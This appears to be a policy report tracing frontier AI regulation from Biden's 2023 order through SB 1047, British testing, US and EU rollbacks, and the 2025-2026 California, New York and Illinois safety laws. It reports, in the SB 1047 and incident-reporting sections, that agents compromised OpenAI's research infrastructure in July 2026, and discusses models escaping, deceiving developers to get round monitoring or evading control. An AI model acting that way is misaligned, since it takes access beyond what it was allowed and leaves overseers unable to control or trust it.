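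Anyone with a computing cluster capable in theory of 10²⁰ operations a second had to report its location and total computing power. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at their peak. At that speed, a cluster would reach the training threshold in 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or eleven and a half days. The order also required the Energy Department to build tests that could assess "near-term extrapolations" of what AI could do. Officials who thought AI was close to its limits would have had little reason to ask for such tests.

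The reporting rules gave the government information but no power to block a model, so a developer could report that its model had done badly in every test and still release it. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, criticised Biden's use of a defence statute to impose reporting on AI companies. The order was also easy to undo, and President Donald Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records.

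### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, thought Congress would not act and did not want to rely on the safety promises that developers had made to the White House. "We don't know who will run these companies in a year or five years," he told legislative hearings, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). He introduced the bill in February 2024. The Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 in May and, after amendments, by 30 to 9 in August, and the Assembly passed it by 48 to 16, according to a legal note by Bustamante. Legislators had been told that the bill was meant to avoid "the more catastrophic possibilities about which experts have raised alarms", in the words of an analysis for the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

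The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. From 2027 a state agency would have reset the compute figure every year, but the $100 million could have changed only with inflation. As training became cheaper, the law could therefore have failed to cover new models that were no safer than those it already covered.

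The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or by a model acting with little human supervision in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable gravity also counted.

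California's 2024 bill required developers to protect a model against theft and adopt a written safety and security protocol before training began. The protocol had to describe how the company would test for critical harm and when it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. It also had to address the possibility that someone could use the model to "create another covered model" in a way that might cause critical harm, so legislators were ready to make companies plan for a form of automated AI research. The bill let developers choose their tests but required "reasonable care", which a court could judge partly by comparing the protocol with those of rival companies.

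The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training and of every copy of the model under its control. This did not include copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves, which the developer had no way to stop. Cloud companies had to be able to cut off a customer who was using enough computing power to train a covered model.

**Use inside the company.** The developer also had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and take reasonable care over safeguards, before using it for anything other than training it, evaluating it or complying with the law. It could not use the model if an unreasonable risk remained. These duties would have applied to a company that used an unreleased model to develop its successor, because that goes beyond training and evaluating the existing model. They would have applied without a sale, a customer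 or a broad reading of a recital.

**Audits and incidents.** From 2026, the bill would have required an independent auditor to check each developer's compliance every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General. Incidents included the "escape" of a model's weights and a model acting on its own other than at a user's request, but only if the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Had the bill been in force when OpenAI's agents compromised the company's own research infrastructure in July 2026, lawyers would have argued about whether the event met that condition.

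**Liability.** If a violation led to death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $200 million, the limits would be $20 million and $60 million. A court could add damages, including punitive damages. The Attorney General could also seek an injunction before any harm occurred, so a judge might have ordered a company to stop using a model on its own premises. The European Commission has no express power to order this.

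### How the developers divided

Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain of this. Amodei, who signed the letter, thought serious misuse of AI might be possible in as little as one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time. In an earlier letter, Anthropic had objected to broad powers to enforce the law before any harm occurred. Wiener had since narrowed those powers and dropped a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division.

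The August letter also explains why a company that expects fast progress might prefer a loosely worded law. Rapid progress makes rules urgent, but it also means that methods of reducing the risk keep changing, so a detailed rule could soon require the wrong thing. Anthropic proposed requiring companies to publish safety plans and giving them reasons to make the plans work, while letting them decide the contents. More prescriptive rules could follow in perhaps two or three years. The argument has merit, but it also serves Anthropic's interests, since the company would be writing its own plan.

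OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter of the same date. The company described AI as a transformation "on par with the creation of the telephone or the internet" and argued that the federal government should regulate it, as it does those technologies. OpenAI made this comparison, a modest one for a company founded to build AGI, to argue about who should make the rules, so it is poor evidence of what the company expected. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

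Meta complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta also argued that developers would stop publishing their models if they could be held responsible for what other people did with them. Google raised concerns too. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building a rival to ChatGPT, supported the bill, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers. Stanford's Fei-Fei Li opposed it.

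Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, challenged the developers' forecasts more directly (2024). In a letter to Wiener, she wrote that the bill was skewed towards "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored harms that people could already observe, such as misinformation and discrimination. To support her claim that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models, she cited a February 2024 paper led by Sayash Kapoor, who later co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. Such clear links between the academic sceptics and a lawmaker's position are rare. However, we can infer little about much stronger models from a lack of evidence about the models of that time.

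Lofgren also feared that nobody would build a business on a model its developer could switch off, but developers that sell access to a model over the internet can already switch it off. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists the scope of this "kill switch" among several points opponents misdescribed.

### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

Two weeks before the decision, Newsom told a technology conference that he was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, and that he worried about the bill's "chilling effect" on the industry. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024).

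Newsom (2024) objected in his veto message of 29 September that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a company used AI in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions, and argued that it would therefore apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model.

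These objections call for different laws. If small models may be dangerous, the law should cover more models, and Biden's order had already set a separate, lower threshold for biological models. If the danger depends on where a model is used, the remedy is a law based on use, like the EU's 2021 draft, which did not cover GPT-3. Newsom's complaint about basic functions also misses the point of testing the model itself. Even if a company uses a model only to summarise documents, a thief who steals it can use it to plan a cyberattack if the model is capable of that.

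Newsom called AI "a technology still in its infancy" and wanted rules based on evidence about how its capabilities were developing. But the governor agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and rejected the view that California should leave the matter to Washington. Newsom seemed to accept that the danger might be real but to want better proof before regulating it in this way. A governor trying to protect an industry might have written the same thing, and Newsom noted in the message that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The veto is therefore weak evidence that Newsom disbelieved the developers. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener.

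### Britain: five principles and a testing institute

Newsom's argument that rules should depend on how AI is used had been British policy for eighteen months. The UK government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (March 2023) gave the example of a chatbot, which poses very different risks when it summarises an article than when it gives medical advice. The white paper set out five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision. Existing regulators would apply the principles in their own fields, with no new AI regulator and, at first, no new law.

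Ministers expected to require regulators to "have due regard" to the principles later, but only if the voluntary arrangement fell short. In the foreword, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, warned against "rushing to legislate too early" and compared AI with satnavs and smartphones, which had also carried risks at some point. According to the main text, AI could have as much impact as "electricity or the internet", a comparison that Narayanan and Kapoor later made.

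Seven months after the March white paper, Donelan's foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". It said AI could change the economy "more quickly than any other technological advance in history". If she believed this, she did not hold the ordinary-technology view that the white paper had implied.

The document accompanied a summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", according to Neuron Makers' *The Rules*. The declaration imposed no duties. Developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft also agreed to give governments more access to their future models before release, Infosecurity Magazine reported.

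In 2023, the new institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), planned to test models for their usefulness to criminals and weapon-makers, their effects on society and the strength of their safeguards. It also planned to test for loss of control by measuring whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people tried to intervene. It might also track automated AI research, meaning how far AI systems could help "create more powerful systems".

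But AISI was "not a regulator" and took no responsibility for decisions to release a model. If it found a serious danger, it could warn ministers and the company, but the company could still release the model. A developer could also give testers too little time or access, or refuse them any. This weaker role let Britain move faster, because the institute could start work without waiting for a statute and could change its tests whenever the models changed. The EU's duties on the same developers did not begin until August 2025.

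Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, saw voluntary testing as a temporary measure. The Independent reported that he thought "binding requirements" would probably be necessary, but that it was time to move quickly without laws. He left office in July 2024 without having introduced any binding requirements.

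## 2025 to mid-2026: Governments withdraw, postpone or block rules

Between January 2025 and July 2026, the United States revoked its order on large training runs and tried to stop states from writing their own AI laws. Britain delayed its promised law on the most powerful models, and the EU postponed most of its rules on high-risk systems. The governments mostly cited competition, the cost of compliance and late paperwork. They did not give disbelief in AGI as their reason in any of the measures, although one of the White House's senior AI advisers openly expressed that disbelief on social media.

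### The US repeal and the AI Action Plan

Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed a replacement, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Agencies had to identify everything they had done under the old order and suspend, revise or rescind whatever might obstruct American "dominance" in AI. Trump justified the change by saying that existing policies held back innovation and that AI systems must be free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The order is little more than a page long and contains no forecast of what AI will be able to do.

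The order also called for a plan within 180 days, and the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that July. It promised "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance—all at once", which, taken literally, is a forecast of transformative AI. But officials also expected to see AI complementing Americans' work, "not replacing it", and thought the main obstacle was "limited and slow adoption", especially in large organisations and in fields such as healthcare. Narayanan and Kapoor think such caution is healthy, but the White House wanted a "try-first" culture.

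The plan's argument against regulation is about winning a race. It describes AI as "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". Vice President JD Vance had warned in Paris that onerous rules would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. Someone who expected AGI in 2027 could have agreed with both statements. Dean Ball, who worked on the plan, expected transformative AI.

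Parts of the plan do address frontier risk. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy in an archive of AI policy documents, includes a warning that the most powerful systems may pose "novel national security risks in the near future", such as cyberattacks and help with biological or nuclear weapons. The White House gave the job of evaluating them to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's renamed AI Safety Institute. It also recommended:

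- research on interpretability (working out why a model produced a particular output), on AI control and on resistance to attack;
- data centres for military and intelligence work that could withstand the most capable foreign states;
- intelligence gathering on foreign frontier AI projects;
- a rule that institutions with federal research money buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers.

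The White House wanted enforcement instead of voluntary promises for DNA synthesis, but for frontier models it proposed evaluation "in partnership with" developers, with no power to compel a test or stop a release. It justified control research by saying that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence, which is a narrower worry than people losing control of AI altogether.

### What American officials said about AGI

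David Sacks, Trump's special adviser on AI, had co-signed the plan's introduction. Less than three weeks after it appeared, he wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" and that predictions of mass job losses were "as overhyped as AGI itself". He argued that the pessimists had assumed one model would begin improving itself and leave every rival behind (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*). Instead, he said, five American companies kept overtaking one another with models of similar ability, and open models offered 80% to 90% of the capability at 10% to 20% of the cost. He added that people still had to give the models context, prompt them heavily and check the results, and that models were "still at zero" at setting their own objectives.

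Close competition is evidence against one company pulling far ahead, but all five could still speed up together if each automated its research. The point about supervision was reasonable in August 2025 but is weaker now that OpenAI's agents finish many research tasks without anyone stepping in.

Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, described the race with China as a contest to get most of the world using American chips, models and applications, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). A country would win that race by market share, as it might in aircraft or telephones. An official who expected machines to take over AI research within a few years would probably care more about which country developed such machines first.

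Some critics thought governments believed the developers too readily. Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, cites a survey of 475 AI researchers in which 76% thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, though the question was about one route to AGI and not its date. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* lists "regulatory inaction" among the ways both Biden and Trump helped American companies in a "race to AGI". If that is right, belief in AGI can lead to as little regulation as disbelief, because a government that expects AGI to bring a decisive advantage may not want to slow its own companies down. The Action Plan's comparison of AI to the space race fits this explanation, but Sacks's post does not fit it.

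### Attempts to block state laws

Without a federal law, any binding American rules on frontier models would probably come from the states. In 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to a budget bill. Alvarez (2025) traces the ban's drafts in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, written for the Center for American Progress, a think tank that opposed the ban. The ban would have stopped states from enforcing laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI, including existing laws, but would have let them keep laws that "facilitate" it.

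Senator Ted Cruz's version dropped the House's exemption for criminal law. Alvarez thinks it could have overridden laws such as Utah's against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Cruz tied the ban to federal broadband grants so that it would qualify for a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. A late compromise shortened the ban to five years, but Marsha Blackburn, who had co-sponsored the compromise, withdrew her support. She feared that technology companies would "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" until Congress passed its own protections. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

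The lopsided vote is weak evidence of what senators thought of AI. Alvarez, who welcomed the result, attributes it to poor drafting and the budget procedure rather than to near-unanimous opposition to blocking state laws. The following March, Blackburn drafted a bill that would override conflicting state laws.

A ten-year ban on state AI laws is plausible if AI will spread over decades. Alvarez calls that length excessive, because large language models did not exist ten years earlier and industry leaders were predicting AGI within the next ten. But big technology companies lobbied for the ban, and the usual complaint was the burden of complying with many different state laws. The companies' reason was presumably not that they expected AI to progress slowly.

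Trump took up the same complaint in November 2025, calling for one federal standard "instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". In December he signed an order aimed at a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, recounts. Preemption means that federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. A president cannot do this broadly without Congress, so Trump told four agencies to look for other ways:

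| Agency | Task | Progress by 22 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | Set it up on 9 January |
| Commerce Department | List "onerous" state laws and make those states ineligible for certain broadband funds | Had not published the list or the funding notice |
| Federal Communications Commission | Consider a federal disclosure standard that would displace state ones | Was waiting for Commerce's list |
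| Federal Trade Commission | Explain when its powers over deceptive business practices override state law | Had missed its March deadline |

The Justice Department's first success came in Colorado, whose AI Act covered ordinary uses of AI, such as in hiring and lending decisions. Newsom had seemed to prefer this kind of law to SB 1047. Musk's company xAI sued over the Act on 9 April 2026. Two weeks later the department joined the case, and the state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement.

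In June 2026 two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft bill that would preempt state rules on developing AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people used AI. This freeze was much shorter and narrower than the one proposed about a year earlier, which Jung attributes to the search for votes in both parties and not to any new forecast. By June the administration was turning towards controls on frontier models.

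### Britain renames its institute and delays its bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models, so the government that succeeded Sunak's did not start from disbelief. The King's Speech that July, which set out the government's plans for new laws, repeated the aim in vaguer terms. By the end of 2025 the government had not introduced a bill.

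The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers were delaying the bill to align with the Trump administration, and that they worried it would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. By June, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, wanted a more comprehensive bill that also covered the use of copyrighted work to train AI, and this pushed the bill into a later session of Parliament. These reasons for delay would have applied whatever ministers thought about AGI.

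In February 2025 Kyle also renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle did not justify the change by doubting that advanced AI could be dangerous. If anything, the narrower remit put more weight on the most severe risks. It also suited the American government, which had made "ideological bias" one of its main complaints.

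### The EU postpones its product rules

The EU delayed its rules even though Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had publicly accepted something close to the developers' forecasts. In May, in her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), she recalled that when the EU negotiated its current budget, it thought AI "would only approach human reasoning around 2050", and added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." She was arguing for a more flexible budget, because the EU had allocated 90% of the current one in advance. She did not mention the AI Act.

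More than 70 scientists asked von der Leyen to retract the remark (RTÉ, *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*). They complained that the Commission had relied on technology executives, including Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, according to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*. A spokesperson answered that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI in 2026, only observing that progress had been faster than older forecasts. In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, Shrishak and Birhane (2025) argued that the Commission relied on the views of American technology chiefs in AI policy generally. Two days after their article, the Commission gave the industry a delay it wanted, not a law built around AGI.

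The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. Under the proposal, the high-risk rules would start once technical standards and other guidance were ready, with a delay of at most 16 months, according to SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025). The Act sets broad requirements, such as accuracy and human oversight, and the standards describe how a company can meet them. The Parliament adopted its amendments in March 2026, and the Council gave final approval on 29 June, according to the law firm CMS (2026). The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), sets fixed dates instead of tying the start to the standards. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied.

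| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, education, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
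| Duties on general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

Lawmakers blamed the delay on late standards and on member states that had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. They argued that starting on time would have raised companies' costs too much. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, said that "this is not about rolling back the rules", Jawa Pos reported. But the law firm Slaughter and May's *AI Act changes* also described "intense lobbying" for a delay, and Reuters linked the delay to "Big Tech pushback" in Mukherjee and Meijer (2025), *Commission proposes delay to AI Act to 2027 in 'digital Omnibus' proposal*. The standards were late, which helped companies that opposed the rules. Neither explanation depends on doubts about AGI.

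Lawmakers may still have seen little risk in the delay because they assumed AI would progress slowly. At the four-month doubling rate that Anthropic reports, the length of task that AI can handle would grow 16-fold during the 16-month delay for high-risk uses. The law's preamble discusses the costs of starting on time, but not how much the systems might change in the meantime. An annex that classifies AI for product inspectors lists "Agentic AI" under "other emerging AI technologies".

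The amended Act also confirms an exemption for high-risk systems already on the market. If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the new date, it can keep selling that type without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. This suits an X-ray machine that stays the same for years, but lawyers will have to argue about which update counts as significant when a company updates its software every few weeks.

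The EU delayed other duties mainly because standards were missing, but the duties on general-purpose models did not depend on those standards and had already applied for almost a year. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the Omnibus neither suspended nor deferred them. Lawmakers did remove the Commission's power to use a formal legal act to approve a code of practice for these models, reasoning that such codes have limited legal effect. But they also gave the AI Office sole charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office can inspect the company's premises and impose daily penalties for non-compliance of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover.

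## 2025 to 2026: Laws that make developers publish and follow their own safety plans

While the US federal government and the EU were withdrawing or postponing other rules, California, New York and Illinois passed laws on frontier developers, and the EU published a code of practice for them. All four share a design that lawmakers can support without agreeing on when transformative AI will arrive. A developer writes a safety framework describing how it tests its models for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. It must publish the framework, at least in summary, and follow it.

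Suppose a company's framework promises that, once a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the company will keep the model off the market until it has blocked that help. Until a model can do this, the promise requires little more than some testing. Once one can, whether next spring or in 2050, the company must keep its promise, and no legislature has to act first. Legislators who disagree about the date by decades can therefore vote for the same text.

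Some supporters of these laws likened AI to ordinary technologies. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois law in the state's House, compared it with cars, electricity and air travel, for which governments had built safeguards so that people could trust them, the Daily Herald reported. Yet the law he sponsored covers models "evading the control" of their developers.

### From a veto to a common text

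California's SB 53 grew out of Newsom's veto of SB 1047. In 2025 a group of experts gave Newsom a report that strongly emphasized transparency and reporting, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 to include its findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and called it a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

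The new law resembled Anthropic's August 2024 proposal that companies publish safety plans and decide the contents themselves. California no longer required developers to take reasonable care or to be able to shut a model down. The legislature only observed that safety would "depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". The law's opening findings, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), state that "there is concern that" advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, including loss of control. They add that models from smaller companies may also become dangerous, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The legislature took the developers' warnings seriously but did not commit itself to a timetable.

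New York's legislature had passed a different bill, the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed changes with the legislature, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced most of the text with California's. Illinois followed on 6 July, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that the act goes further than the other two laws by requiring a yearly independent audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard, because developers sell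 their models in all three states.

The EU's rules have a similar design, but much of the detail is in a code that developers can choose whether to sign. Article 55 of the AI Act briefly sets out the duties for models with systemic risk, and the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how a developer can meet them. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the working groups that wrote it. The chapter's stated objectives begin with the internal market and the uptake of AI, which are typical concerns of product law, but its commitments apply only to the most capable models.

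| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | Illinois: AI Safety Measures Act | EU: safety chapter of the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | AI Act duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Trigger | Training above 10²⁶ operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California | Model with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations, whose developer has signed |
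| Risk covered | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident | Same as California | Same as California | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; others the developer identifies |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if someone may die or suffer serious injury imminently | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
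| Outside checks | None required | None required | Independent audit every year | Independent evaluators test the model, with exceptions |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who work on severe risks | No section on whistleblowers | Protects staff who work on severe risks | The EU's general whistleblower directive covers reports of breaches of the AI Act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
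| Who can update the definitions | The legislature, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology | The legislature, after yearly advice; a state office can make rules to implement the act | The legislature, after yearly advice from the emergency management agency | The Commission can change the compute threshold by delegated act |

### Who has to write a plan

The American threshold covers the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Anyone who trains a model above it is a "frontier developer", who must publish basic facts about the model when they release it and report serious incidents. Only a "large frontier developer", whose revenue passed $500 million in the previous calendar year, has to write a framework.

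The revenue test spares small companies, as intended, but it is less suited to dangers that can arise before a company has customers. A start-up that had raised billions from investors but sold almost nothing could train a model above the threshold and use it to automate its own research without needing a safety framework, unless an affiliated company brought in enough revenue. All three states also reserve their main civil penalties for large developers. The EU's rules on systemic risk have no revenue test.

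The states define a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that developing, storing, using or deploying a model will contribute materially to harm on the scale in the table. The harm must also come from a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that anyone could find in similar form elsewhere, so a model that repeats a chemistry textbook does not count.

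The words "single incident" narrow the definition further. If an AI system gradually took over decisions at a thousand companies, and no resulting loss came near $1 billion, the total might be enormous and still fall outside it.

### Turning a company's promise into a legal duty

California requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company "approaches" ten topics, including the capabilities it treats as dangerous, the safeguards it applies when a model has them, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and its response to incidents. The company chooses the tests and decides how much danger is acceptable. But once it publishes the framework, it must "implement" and "comply with" it, and the Attorney General can sue if it doesn't. The company also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that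 were reasonable and made in good faith.

SB 53 lets a company change its safety plan if it publishes any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. A developer that found a safeguard too slow or too expensive could therefore weaken the plan to avoid violating it, and would only have to explain the change publicly. A company may also have a good reason to revise its plan, such as learning that an old test no longer detects the danger it was meant to detect. The law does not distinguish that kind of revision from one that weakens the plan's protections.

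The fines give a company little reason to worry. The law, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), limits them to $1 million per violation. That is 0.01% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, while a European company of the same size could be fined 3%, or €300 million. An attorney general could allege several violations at once. Even so, embarrassment and the risk of a lawsuit from someone the model has harmed probably put more pressure on the company than the fines do.

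New York and Illinois also forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact details, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. Neither state can refuse the filing on the grounds that a model is dangerous, so the requirement is not a safety licence. None of the three laws expressly gives an official the power to stop a model.

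### Models that a company keeps for itself

All three state laws require the framework to cover how the company reviews risks and safeguards before a "decision to deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally". It must also cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including "risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". This wording plainly covers a company that gives an unreleased model to thousands of research agents, whereas under the EU's AI Act a lawyer has to follow a chain of recitals to reach that conclusion. None of the state laws defines "extensively", though, so a trial by a few dozen staff may not count.

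Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California, the company sets the alternative schedule. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the responsible office to agree to it, and Illinois has a similar condition. The summaries are confidential. Officials see what the company concluded from tests it chose, and the laws do not let them order another test.

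The public learns less, because a developer must publish a report on a model's risks only when it "deploys" the model, meaning it makes the model available to a third party. A company that kept its best model for its own research would never have to publish a report on it. New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, so California's might be the only state law to cover an unreleased model running in a Californian data centre.

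The EU's code is worded more strongly than the state laws. In the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, signatories commit to setting criteria for acceptable risk and then deciding whether to proceed with a model's development, release or use. The state laws require a company to describe how it reviews such decisions, whereas a signatory to the code promises to make them by its stated criteria. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) summarises this as a "go/no-go" decision. The developer still sets the criteria and makes the decision, and the commitment may not be binding for a model that never reaches the European market, because the Act may not apply.

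### How much has to go wrong before anyone reports it

Loss of control appears in the states' definition of catastrophic risk, so companies have to plan for it. The duty to report it is narrower. A "critical safety incident" is one of the following:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
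- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" occurs;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

These state laws would not require a developer to report the theft of its model's weights, even if the model were the most capable in the world, as long as the thieves had not yet hurt anybody. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the theft alone would be a serious incident. If a model escaped from its developer's computers and did nothing harmful, the developer would have to report it under the state laws only if the model had used deception and materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

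In July 2026, when SB 53 was in force, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. Under these definitions, if nobody died or was injured and no catastrophe followed, the duty to report would depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and how much more likely a catastrophe had become, both of which OpenAI would have been the first to judge.

Loss of control is also one of the four risks that signatories to the EU's code must always manage, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. A sample framework by METR (2025), written for companies that follow the code, covers large-scale harm from models that a company develops, sells "or use[s]". After a serious incident, signatories must send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then updates every four weeks until they resolve the problem,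 and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists what they must report, including the chain of events, the model's part in it and a root cause analysis.

New York and Illinois give companies 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. In Illinois, the 72 hours begin when the company knows enough to hold a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so it cannot delay a report by leaving its investigation unfinished. California's 15 days begin when the company discovers the incident, which gives it more room to argue about when that was.

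### Auditors and employees

An outsider, or an insider willing to speak, has to notice when a company departs from its plan. Illinois relies partly on auditors for this. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have people with expertise in frontier safety and must see unredacted documents, although the developer can require them to read the documents on its premises and take no copies. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report.

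The auditor reports on compliance and internal controls, not on whether the company's tests were good enough, so a company that promised one modest test and ran it would probably pass. The EU's code calls for "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" to test the model itself, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. These evaluators might find that a model is dangerous even though the company has followed every step of its plan.

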